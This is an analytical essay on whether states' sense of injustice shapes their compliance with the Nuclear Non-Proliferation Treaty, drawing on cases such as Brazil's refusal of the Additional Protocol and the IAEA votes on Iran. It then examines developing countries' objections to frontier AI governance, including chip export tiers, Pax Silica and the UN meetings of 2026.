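A permanent treaty is also less secure than it sounds, since any member can still withdraw. Successive periods with automatic renewal could have given non-nuclear states nearly the same protection while keeping a date on which the five nuclear powers had to ask for their consent. The safety argument therefore justifies extending the treaty in 1995, but it does not show that members had to make it permanent on those terms.

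## Whether perceived injustice changes how states comply

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have gone on calling it unfair in the three decades since they made it permanent, yet only North Korea has left. Perhaps the complaints are "cheap talk", statements that cost a government nothing and have no effect on what it does. Tannenwald's reply, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, was that resentful members refuse to do more than they have already promised. The objection and the reply can both be right, because a state can comply with a treaty, or fail to, in five ways:

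- joining it
- keeping its core promises, which for most NPT members means not building a bomb and accepting basic safeguards
- accepting stricter rules that come later
- helping to punish members that cheat
- leaving

The evidence that a sense of injustice matters is strongest for stricter rules and suggestive for punishment. It is weak for the other three.

### Where resentment is cheap to act on

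A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that builds a bomb risks sanctions, an attack on its facilities and a neighbour that builds one too. Leaving the treaty carries most of the same risks, because other governments will assume that a bomb comes next. Refusing a new kind of inspection is much less risky. Abstaining when others vote to punish Iran is also much less risky, since many countries would share the harm from an Iranian bomb. Staying out of the treaty has become harder. In 1968 a country that declined to join was one of many, but today nearly all the countries outside the treaty have nuclear weapons.

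Bargaining experiments, which Harald Müller drew on in *Justice and the Nonproliferation Regime* (2019), suggest that people will give up money to reject an unfair deal. In the best known, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their shares, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Players often reject very unequal offers, even though a purely selfish player would accept any offer above zero.

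The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained this by assuming that people dislike having less than others. In their model, a player who receives x while the other receives a larger amount y values the result at

x − α(y − x)

where α measures how much she minds being behind. Suppose the sum is 1 and the offer is a share s below one half. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to her and rejecting is worth zero, so she rejects any offer below α/(1 + 2α). If α is 1, she turns down anything under a third.

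In the game, a player who rejects an offer wipes out the proposer's share as well as her own, but a country that leaves the nuclear treaty does not remove any American warheads. If rejection left the proposer's share untouched, the player in this model would accept any offer, because refusing would make her poorer and put her further behind. On this reasoning, resentment should show up mainly where a refusal deprives the nuclear powers of something they want. Leaving the treaty would probably alarm a country's neighbours more than it would alarm Washington, whereas refusing stricter inspections withholds something Washington has wanted for decades.

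The formula covers only unequal shares. People also get angry when someone breaks a bargain, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf thinks this anger matters most in the nuclear case. In his policy brief for the Belfer Center, he argues that such anger could lead some states not to help enforce the treaty, even though they would not want anyone else to get the bomb.

Cecilia Albin, who has studied fairness in international negotiations for decades, warned against assuming that findings from social psychology apply to conflicts between states. People's sense of fairness may still influence governments through voters. *Fair Play?* (2020), a study of American attitudes to trade, starts from the observation that governments feel they must show the public that their trading partners made equal sacrifices. *Fairness According to Whom?* found in a national survey experiment that a concern for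 "principled fairness" made Americans more favourable to trade policies that benefit both countries.

Arms control is further from most people's lives than trade. *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025) reports a survey experiment on arms control, but it tests the influence of political elites, and only in NATO countries, whose citizens live under nuclear protection. The resentment discussed here is felt by governments such as those of Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, so the case has to rest mainly on what those governments have done.

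### Keeping the core promise

In the 1960s some people predicted that 20 to 25 states could soon have nuclear weapons. Nine have them today, and Scheinman (2021) points out that the total had not changed in thirty years, because South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea acquired some. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. If resentment often drove members to build a bomb, more states would have one.

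But the treaty may not be the cause of the restraint. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* illustrates this with three imaginary countries. The first never wanted a bomb and joined gladly. The second wanted a bomb but joined under pressure from its allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then held it back. The third has new leaders who regret that their predecessors joined, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. All three appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons, although the treaty made no difference to the first.

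Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in a 2016 article. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then paired members with non-members that were very similar on that and other measures. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

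CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but does not call it proof. Governments that want nuclear weapons have strong reasons to hide it, so no model can fully account for their intentions. Hidden differences in intent would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

If the estimate is roughly right, the treaty restrained its members even while many of them were condemning it. This counts against the strong claim that an unfair treaty cannot work. But Fuhrmann and Lupu compared members with non-members, so their estimate does not show whether resentment of unfairness weakens restraint. Testing that would require comparing resentful members with contented ones.

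Most explanations of why countries seek nuclear weapons start from security. In these accounts, a government considers its enemies and whether a powerful ally will protect it, and the fairness of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hardly matters. Knopf accepts that this fits many cases but notes that the enemy is sometimes one of the five nuclear-weapon states. Indian officials, for example, have often named China's arsenal as a reason for India's. In such cases, what the five do with their weapons matters directly, though more as a threat than as an injustice.

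Maria Rublee, in *Taking Stock of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, offers a more social explanation. She separates three reasons for restraint:

- persuasion, when leaders come to believe that they should not have the bomb
- conformity, when they still want it but care more about approval or disapproval from others
- identification, when they follow the example of a country that matters to them

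Leaders who sincerely reject nuclear weapons can think the treaty unfair and still not want any, but leaders who hold back to win approval have less reason to do so if they lose respect for the governments whose approval they were seeking. Rublee's example is Japan, which has had American protection throughout, so her work helps explain how resentment could weaken restraint but does not show that it has.

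### Joining and leaving

Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, observes that giving up nuclear weapons has a drawback for every state, because no state knows what threats it will face in the distant future. Most states have joined the treaty anyway.

India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that perceived injustice can keep states out, but its private papers show both principled objections and a wish to keep the option of building a bomb. Brazil also refused for decades, then joined in 1998 although the five recognized nuclear-weapon states still had their arsenals. Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report to that year's review conference, attributes the decision to the end of the Cold War and the stronger review process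 that members agreed in 1995. Brazil's congress approved membership on the understanding that the arms race would end and nuclear weapons would be eliminated.

The promises of 1995 may have helped to bring Brazil into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Brazil had already agreed with Argentina in 1991 to place all its nuclear material under inspection, so joining in 1998 added little to its obligations. Resentment may have delayed Brazil, but it is harder to say that a fairer treaty would have brought it in sooner, because a military government with its own nuclear ambitions ruled the country until 1985.

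Only one state, North Korea, has withdrawn from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so there is almost no evidence on whether perceived injustice leads states to leave. North Korea was building a bomb and in open confrontation with the United States, so its withdrawal can be explained without perceived injustice. Iranian legislators have been debating withdrawal since the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, but the attacks gave them a security motive as well as a grievance.

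### Negotiating stricter rules

Once a treaty exists, members can tighten it only by persuading one another. In *Bargaining over Weapons*, Albin and Daniel Druckman examined twenty arms-control negotiations, ten bilateral and ten multilateral. They compared how effective each outcome was with whether the parties had followed principles of procedural and distributive justice.

Procedural justice had a strong effect in the bilateral talks, though half of those cases largely accounted for it. It had no detectable effect in the multilateral talks, where distributive justice was associated with more substantial agreements.

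The samples are small. With ten cases, a simple correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in the multilateral talks. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since two governments that badly want an agreement are likely to treat each other well while negotiating it. And the study measured the agreements that negotiators reached, not how governments behaved afterwards. Its result on distributive justice is still the more useful one for the NPT, which has some 190 members, because it suggests that including more countries in negotiations will achieve little if the terms stay lopsided.

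In *The Role of Justice in Compliance Behavior*, Marco Fey, Aviv Melamud and Harald Müller study how West Germany behaved inside the treaty from the 1960s to the 1980s. They find that its complaints of injustice led to "contested compliance", in which the member and its critics dispute what the rules require.

West Germany feared that inspections would burden its nuclear industry and expose trade secrets while British and French competitors escaped them. In 1967 the United States and Britain offered to let inspectors into their civilian plants, partly to answer this complaint. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 but ratified it only in 1975. That year it also agreed to sell Brazil, then outside the treaty, the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. The US government was furious, but the West German government insisted that the sale was legal because safeguards would cover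 it.

The German case shows that rich countries can also resent the treaty, and that resentment can affect how a member reads its duties without leading it to break them. But the contract with Brazil was also worth billions, and a government with no sense of grievance might have wanted it just as much. *Justice and Compliance Behaviour*, a related conference paper by Fey, Melamud and Müller, proposed a more systematic approach. Researchers would count claims about justice in members' speeches, rank breaches of the rules by gravity, and see whether the two go together. The paper argues from selected examples that such claims can lead to non-compliance and eventually to a crisis in the treaty. Because the examples were chosen to illustrate this sequence, they cannot show how often it happens. That would also require studying members that complained just as loudly but did not break the rules.

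In *Notions of Justice in the Biological Weapons Control Regime*, Una Becker-Jakob (2011) carried out part of such a count for a different treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. She analysed 75 statements that 17 governments made at its review conferences between 1980 and 2006, searching for about fifty signal terms, such as "non-discriminatory" and "impartiality". She classed a claim as one of justice when a government presented itself as entitled to something, and as one of interest when it referred only to security, power or profit.

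It was often hard to tell appeals to justice from statements of need or interest. Developing countries wanted richer members to share biotechnology, as the convention promises. Nigeria and South Africa said they needed help to fight disease but did not claim to be entitled to it, whereas Indonesia cited a legal right. Calls to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries could reflect either a belief in equal opportunity or a wish for economic growth.

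Becker-Jakob also found some evidence that appeals to fairness can be empty talk. After the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001, several governments that had been reluctant to accept inspections could safely demand them, knowing that Washington would block any. Russia, Cuba, Iran, India and Pakistan were among those that did so. They called for "balanced" and "non-discriminatory" verification, but offered so few concrete proposals that she thought the phrases might be just habit.

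Other complaints did have consequences. At the 2006 review conference, members discussed a plan to help countries write the convention's bans into national law, as the convention already required. The non-aligned states would accept it only together with a matching plan on sharing technology, so neither passed. But a negotiator who cared nothing for justice would also have asked for something in return. The episode shows that developing countries withhold agreement to new measures, but it doesn't show whether they do so because they see the rules as unjust.

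Tannenwald is more confident, calling the evidence "strong" that non-nuclear states hold back because new measures seem unfair, not because they would be ineffective. Her evidence is largely what delegates say, and that many of them otherwise support the treaty. But a measure can also be fair and effective and still be bad for a particular country's business. Weighing perceived unfairness against commercial interest requires a close look at a country that has both motives.

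### Brazil and the Additional Protocol

Under basic safeguards, inspectors mainly check the nuclear material that a state has declared. The Additional Protocol helps them find undeclared material and plants. It requires the state to report more, including where it makes centrifuge parts, and to let inspectors visit more places at short notice. About 140 states have brought a protocol into force. Brazil, which enriches uranium, has refused to sign one since the 1990s.

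Brazil has a good record on its core promises. Its constitution bans all non-peaceful nuclear activity. In 2015 it reported that all 25 of its nuclear facilities were under safeguards and that inspectors from the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency made about 60 visits a year. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), which scores countries on their nuclear conduct, gave Brazil 43 points out of 61 for non-proliferation and found that it meets its obligations but remains reluctant about the protocol.

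In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept further safeguards only after the five nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarming. It told the 2015 conference that nobody should use proliferation as a "pretext" for new restrictions on countries that have already given up the bomb. Brazil also has more practical reasons for resisting further safeguards. It developed its own enrichment technology and intends to protect its commercial secrets, and it is building a nuclear-powered submarine whose fuel will need special inspection arrangements.

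The position had not changed by the next decade. Brazil (2026) told the review conference in May that the protocol is voluntary, that its present inspections already provide credible assurances, and that non-proliferation cannot progress in isolation from disarmament. It added that the IAEA has consistently found no diversion of declared material. This is reassuring, but the protocol is meant to help inspectors find undeclared material. The joint agency with Argentina is a better argument, since Argentina, as a neighbour and former rival, has its own reasons to inspect carefully.

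Comparing Brazil with countries that share its complaint helps separate grievance from interest. The six members of the New Agenda Coalition take a common position on disarmament, and four of them (Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) have accepted the protocol. So has Indonesia, which often delivers the Non-Aligned Movement's protests. The coalition's other two members have particular reasons for refusing. Egypt objects to accepting more obligations while Israel remains outside the treaty, and Brazil has centrifuges and a submarine to protect. Resentment over disarmament is therefore not enough to make a country refuse the protocol. It may better explain why many countries that have accepted the protocol still oppose making it compulsory, since that would turn a choice into another duty for states without nuclear weapons.

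Brazil's conduct in other settings also suggests self-interest rather than a sense of injustice. When inspectors came to its enrichment plant at Resende in 2004, Brazil kept the centrifuges behind screens, and the two sides eventually settled on a partial view. Brazil would need to hide the machines to guard their design, but not to protest about American warheads.

It would be easier to tell the two motives apart if the circumstances behind one of them changed. If the five made real progress on disarmament and Brazil still refused, its stated condition would look like an excuse. The New START cuts that began in 2011 did not change Brazil's position, though Brazil could fairly answer that the United States and Russia were modernising their forces at the same time. If Brazil signed after securing its secrets and its submarine, while the five kept their arsenals, that would also suggest self-interest.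 This second test may come first, because Brazil has been negotiating special procedures for the submarine with both inspection agencies since 2022. The best evidence would be internal papers like India's from 1968.

On current evidence, Brazil's commercial and naval interests are probably enough to explain its refusal to conclude a protocol. The grievance still makes the refusal respectable at home and among other developing countries. It also makes the refusal harder to reverse, because a president who wanted to sign would have to explain why Brazil had dropped a condition that the five had not met. Others can agree with the complaint without accepting the refusal. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks support for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, supports disarmament by the five as strongly as Brazil does, but still recommends that Brazil conclude a protocol.

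A norm against superintelligence would face this problem sooner than the NPT did. The IAEA has used the same basic model for safeguards since the early 1970s, but a limit on training compute would need tightening whenever better methods let developers build more capable systems with less compute. Resentful governments could keep all their original commitments and still let the norm fail by refusing to update the limits.

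### Punishing violators

Tannenwald thinks the most serious consequence of resentment is that the nuclear powers cannot get other members to care more about cheating by Iran and North Korea. Matthew Kroenig (2016) tested a version of this idea in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, comparing the size of the American arsenal in each year from 1945 to 2011 with what other states did. He found no relationship between arsenal size and whether states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether suppliers gave sensitive help to states without them, or how states voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council.

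This is a problem for the view that smaller arsenals increase cooperation, but it is a weaker test of whether fairness matters. Knopf agrees with Tannenwald that non-nuclear states look mainly for signs of whether the five nuclear-weapon states mean to keep their weapons for good. A state can shrink its arsenal while giving stronger signs that it plans to keep the rest. The Security Council is also an odd place to look for resentment among non-nuclear states, since the five cast a third of its votes.

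Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, reviews the arguments about whether disarmament helps non-proliferation. In security, bargaining within the treaty, norms, domestic politics and individual psychology, he finds reasons to expect a link and reasons to expect none. American cuts could even backfire if allies doubted US protection and wanted their own bomb. Since none of the arguments holds everywhere, he concludes that there is probably some link, stronger in some cases than in others, and that real commitment to disarmament would help modestly. He regards fairness as the most powerful reason to expect a link. His review carefully judges which arguments are plausible, but it does not measure the effect.

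Votes on Iran come closer to a direct test. In September 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, including Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and this time Brazil voted in favour. Between the votes, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had done nothing about disarmament, while Iran had broken the IAEA's seals and resumed work on enrichment. Iran's conduct seems to have mattered more than the treaty's unfairness, at least to Brazil.

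The same vote also provides a small piece of evidence on the other side. Egypt supported the resolution after its sponsors added a line about a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which the United States had at first resisted because it implicitly referred to Israel. This gesture towards fairness appears to have helped win Egypt's vote for enforcement, though the resolution would have passed without that vote.

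Brazil changed course again in June 2010, when it and Turkey voted against new Security Council sanctions on Iran. The two had just negotiated a deal under which Iran would send some of its uranium abroad, and the other powers had dismissed it. Turkey is a NATO member that hosts American nuclear bombs, so it was hardly voting as one of the treaty's have-nots. Both governments had reason to feel slighted by how the great powers had treated their diplomacy, and cutting warheads would not have removed that grievance about procedure.

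Ford adds in *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"* that Barack Obama's disarmament policy improved the "atmosphere" at treaty meetings without changing any country's stated position. But that policy involved little actual disarmament. A proper test would compare how the same governments responded to similar cheating before and after the five gave up something they valued, which the five have not yet done.

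## What developing countries object to in frontier AI governance, 2023–2026

States that resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty have mostly kept the commitments they made under it but refused to take on new ones. Nearly every rule for frontier AI would be new, so a government that feels left out can refuse to cooperate from the start. It therefore matters whether developing countries object to limits on AI themselves or to being excluded from setting them.

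Mostly they object to being left out. Between 2023 and 2026 few developing countries argued against limiting the most capable models, and several signed a call for stronger oversight. But they have four different complaints, and a say in the rules would not settle all of them:

- They have no seat where governments and companies make the rules.
- They cannot get enough advanced chips or reliable access to the best models.
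- International meetings dwell on distant catastrophes and neglect jobs, poverty and present harms.
- They depend on foreign suppliers, who can raise prices or cut them off.

A country with a seat could push for a different agenda, but it would still need someone to sell it chips.

### Bletchley Park and the count of 118

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration. Three of the countries were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two were Latin American (Brazil and Chile). India, Indonesia and the Philippines also signed, as did China, whose invitation some British politicians had opposed.

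Britain had a sensible reason to keep the meeting small. It wanted to discuss the most capable models, and only a handful of countries had companies that could build them. But the guests also agreed to hold more summits and to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. South Africa was not there, so it had no part in choosing what the summits would be about.

A UN advisory body quantified this complaint in September 2024. It looked at seven international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN, including the Bletchley declaration, the OECD's AI principles and a statement by G7 ministers. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, most of them in the Global South, had joined none. Only seven countries had joined them all: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan.

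Those seven countries are the G7, and only they could have signed the G7 statement, so that half of the finding followed from how the count was set up. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it does not show that anyone excluded all of those countries. A country could adopt the OECD's principles without belonging to the OECD, as Egypt and Peru did. Some governments may have lacked the interest or the officials to follow such meetings. The count also omitted the UN's own work, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021.

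### Three tiers of chip buyers

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three tiers of buyers for advanced AI chips:

- The United States and 18 partners had almost unlimited access. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were the only Asian members of this tier, and no African or Latin American country was in it.
- About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, could buy hardly any.
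- Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Kenya and the Gulf states, had a national limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. A government could double its limit by signing a security agreement with Washington.

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the national limit, so it would hardly have affected most African countries. India and the Gulf states had more to lose because they were planning large data centres. Approved American cloud companies could also build data centres in middle-tier countries without using up those countries' limits. India could therefore have hosted many more chips than its own companies could buy. This would have eased its shortage by making it more dependent on American suppliers.

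The US government defended the restrictions on security grounds, arguing that chips sold freely to third countries might end up in China, or that Chinese companies might rent them in those countries. Seventeen EU members were also in the middle tier, and the European Commission protested too.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Developing countries might have made the same objection, but the administration's remedy was to bargain with buyers one at a time. The same week, Trump toured the Gulf and announced agreements to supply Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with large numbers of American chips.

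The withdrawn rule publicly ranked countries and stated its conditions. Under separate deals, access depends more on what a country can offer Washington, and the Emirates can offer far more than Kenya or Bangladesh. The nuclear suppliers' exception for India similarly went to a country that the United States wanted as a partner.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips, computing power and critical minerals. Singapore was a founding member, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Emrys Schoemaker, who runs a digital governance lab in Geneva, criticizes the coalition in *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), writing that membership depends on geopolitical alignment and that the coalition already decides who may buy compute.

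The second claim goes too far, because Pax Silica rests on a non-binding declaration and the US Commerce Department still decides on export licences. But Schoemaker's larger worry does not depend on that claim. He thinks the American coalition, China's new organisation and the UN's talks all lead a country with few resources to ask whose arrangement it will join, and that it then spends its effort on choosing a bloc instead of working out what it wants.

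India's behaviour suggests the larger developing countries have more freedom than this. The United States at first left India out of Pax Silica, which embarrassed the Indian government at home. India joined on 20 February 2026, while hosting a global AI summit in New Delhi. Seven months later its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, chaired a meeting of Global South countries in New York and told them they must "not accept or legitimise" chokepoints in supply chains, finance or connectivity, according to The New Indian Express' *Global South in front row of global crisis, back row of decision-making* (2026).

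Jaishankar was speaking about trade in general, so he may not have been criticising the coalition India had just joined. India may regard membership as insurance against having a chokepoint used against it. Joining still fits a familiar pattern in which India criticises a hierarchy and accepts a better place in it. Kenya and Bangladesh are much less likely to get such a place.

### New Delhi and Geneva

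The names of the AI summits changed with their agenda. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, Seoul dropped "safety" from the title in 2024, Paris held an "Action" summit in 2025 with India as co-chair, and New Delhi held an "Impact" summit in February 2026. The New Delhi summit, the first in a developing country, gave much more attention to farming, health, languages and access to computing power, and some safety researchers complained that it neglected catastrophic risk.

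Nearly ninety governments and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. India, a developing country, had changed what the summit discussed, but the declaration's charter on spreading access to AI was voluntary and did not oblige anyone to sell or share anything.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to promote development and narrow digital divides, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The dialogue, open to every country, first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026, where the secretary-general, António Guterres, said that every nation needs a seat at the table. However, governments were not there to negotiate a binding text, and the co-chairs were only to summarise the discussion. Developing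 countries thus had equal standing in a forum that could not limit anyone's models, while the United States set the terms for chips outside it.

Two coalitions of Southern campaign groups asked the meeting for much more. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists five demands. The groups want to end "AI extractivism", meaning the taking of cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water from poor countries to build AI that enriches others. They also want governments to hold companies responsible for harm, design fairer rules for data, and fund publicly owned computing power.

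Their remaining demand borrows the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate diplomacy. Every country shares a duty, but those that did most to cause the problem, or are best able to fix it, do more. Applied to AI, this could mean tighter limits for the countries with the largest companies, or payments from them. Like Waslekar's compute ceiling, that would reverse the NPT's arrangement.

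The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change required only richer countries to cut their emissions, and the United States refused to ratify it, partly because China and India had no such duty. In AI governance, a lighter burden for developing countries is easy to defend for Kenya but would be much harder to defend for China, which calls itself a developing country and has some of the world's strongest AI companies.

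### The UN meetings of September 2026

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate raised AI, up from five four years earlier. The figures come from the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, who is also Bangladesh's foreign minister. They include every speaker who raised AI, whether their government wanted more chips or fewer. In closing the debate, Rahman listed rapid technological change alongside war, stalled development and growing inequality, according to allAfrica's *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026).

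Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that she objected to receiving standards and norms that developing nations had not adequately helped to create. She also warned against repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades. Congo has particular reason to worry about this because it mines most of the world's cobalt, used in batteries, and much of its tantalum, used in electronic components, but the profitable work happens elsewhere.

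Wagner objected to standards written without adequate participation by developing countries, not to standards themselves. Congo was represented at the meeting, since it holds an elected seat on the Council for 2026 and 2027. But the list of outside experts who spoke there illustrated her concern, as it included Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, none of whom comes from a developing country. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, Xinhua reported. Wagner's objection would presumably still apply if developing countries had little part in drafting such agreements.

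Two days earlier, a group of leaders had published a joint appeal led by Norway and Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asked for companies to submit their models to mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators access. It also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

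Twenty countries and the European Commission signed, including Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and three rich states, Bahrain, the Emirates and Singapore. No government from Latin America or South Asia signed. Even so, the two African signatures are good evidence that developing countries can support limits on frontier models. The terms probably helped, because the signatories promised to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, and asked that every region have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

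Attendance at the 2023 Bletchley summit does not explain which countries signed the appeal. South Africa signed but had not attended, while India and Brazil had attended but were not on the list of signatories in September. Their absence is weak evidence of opposition, since the appeal was still open and governments can have many reasons for not signing. But it suggests that an early invitation is not enough to get a large developing country to sign.

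Kenya's president, William Ruto, signed the appeal. He then told the Assembly on 23 September that the UN's structure contradicts the sovereign equality the organisation proclaims, and called for reform of the Security Council, according to allAfrica's *Equality 'Ends At the Doors of the Security Council'* (2026). He evidently saw no conflict between wanting more control of AI and wanting a fairer distribution of power. South Africa also signed the appeal while asking for Africa to take part in AI research and governance, as Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance* reports.

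India instead emphasized national control over AI. "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem," Jaishankar told the UN General Assembly on 26 September. According to Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026), he meant that countries should decide which models to develop and how to use them. He also warned that misuse of AI could worsen bias, and said that decisions could not exclude large sections of humanity.

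Wagner's complaint soon applied to another agreement. On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish results in a standard format. Bahrain was the only government from outside Europe and North America, and none of the companies is from a developing country.

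The signatories promised to make evaluation methods more accessible to countries in different regions, and others may still endorse the text. That would not be enough for Wagner, because a government that endorses a finished framework, even one it likes, is accepting a standard it did not help write.

### Superintelligence by name

No developing country appears to have supported or opposed limits on superintelligence by name at the September meetings. One may have done so without attracting much notice, since 128 speeches touched on AI, but campaigners had good reason to notice. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a summary of the week, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The summary credits Guterres, Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland with pressing for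 stronger controls. It names no leader of a developing country, and the joint appeal it welcomes does not contain the word "superintelligence".

The proposal that Kenya and South Africa signed, for a body that would convene states when models cross a capability threshold, comes closest to supporting limits on frontier AI. Such a body could be a first step towards stopping models at a threshold, or it could do no more than hold a meeting. In remarks that Jahangir and Hendrix collected, Pakistan's foreign minister was more sceptical and warned that slowing frontier AI could turn into gatekeeping, but this is more a condition on slowing it than a refusal to do so.

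India's position is the hardest to reconcile with a ban on superintelligence. Taken literally, a right to decide which models to develop would include a right to develop superintelligence. Jaishankar was probably thinking of models for Indian languages and public services, and his reported remarks don't suggest that India wants to build a system nobody can control. But an Indian negotiator could quote him to oppose a ban, much as Iran quotes Article IV of the NPT to defend enrichment.

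There are several possible reasons for the silence. No government had put a treaty on superintelligence before the UN, so nobody had to take a side. Trump's habit of calling all AI "super intelligence", which he repeated in his speech, made the word less useful for discussing a particular danger. A poor country with a small foreign ministry gains little by taking an early position on something it cannot build. The speeches are not evidence that the Global South supports or opposes a ban.

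### Limits that developing countries have supported

The evidence is better on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty on such weapons at a meeting in Costa Rica in February 2023, and West African governments did the same in Sierra Leone in April 2024. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, and no state in Africa or Latin America voted against it.

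Developing countries have also proposed limits on AI at home. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would ban some uses of AI and regulate others according to their risk. This suggests that poorer countries do not see every restriction as an attempt to hold them back.

Both examples concern particular uses, though. A country without an advanced arms industry gives up little by supporting a ban on autonomous weapons, and may expect such weapons to be used against it. A limit on general-purpose models could also affect its hospitals and schools. India, which has a large army and a growing technology industry, was one of only four states to vote against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

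Some people in developing countries object to early regulation itself. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning". *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that he thought countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities and take part in the global AI economy. Enkhbayar no longer speaks for his government, but his worry is understandable, because a country that has built little AI would face rules written for companies like OpenAI.

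Such arguments persuade people because of the benefits they hope AI will bring. According to Reuters, the International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 per cent over ten years under the right conditions. That is roughly 0.4 per cent a year, which is useful but not transformative. The World Bank is much more hopeful, and says AI could deliver a century's development in a decade if countries fix their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. Those gaps would remain even if nobody limited AI. Most of the applications in question also seem to need cheap, dependable models more than superintelligence, so a high enough limit could leave them unaffected.

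The complaint about distant risks is somewhat weaker than it was. In 2023 a minister could reasonably say that loss of control was speculation while unemployment was real. By September 2026 AI agents had broken into a company's systems and a government's health database, and Reuters reported that such breaches were among the reasons leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America were concerned. A government with few security specialists has more to fear from such agents than Australia does.

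### What different countries want

The bloc that appears in headlines as the Global South includes governments with incompatible wishes.

| Group | Main demand | September appeal |
|---|---|---|
| India | Freedom to choose its own models, and more power in world institutions | Not on the list |
| Brazil | Regulation, with the UN at the centre | Not on the list |
| Gulf states | Advanced chips, and a place among the countries that set standards | Bahrain and the Emirates signed |
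| Kenya and South Africa | Oversight, with African participation | Both signed |
| Southern campaign groups | Control of companies, and public computing power | Did not apply |

Brazil and India belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 putting the UN at the centre of AI governance. Pizarro (2026), in *Lula x Trump*, describes the positions that Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and Trump took at the UN in 2026 as diametrically opposed, with AI regulation among the subjects that divided them. Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI. India has avoided such a clash with Washington. It signed the BRICS statement and also joined Pax Silica, and it would have something to lose in both camps if it had to choose.

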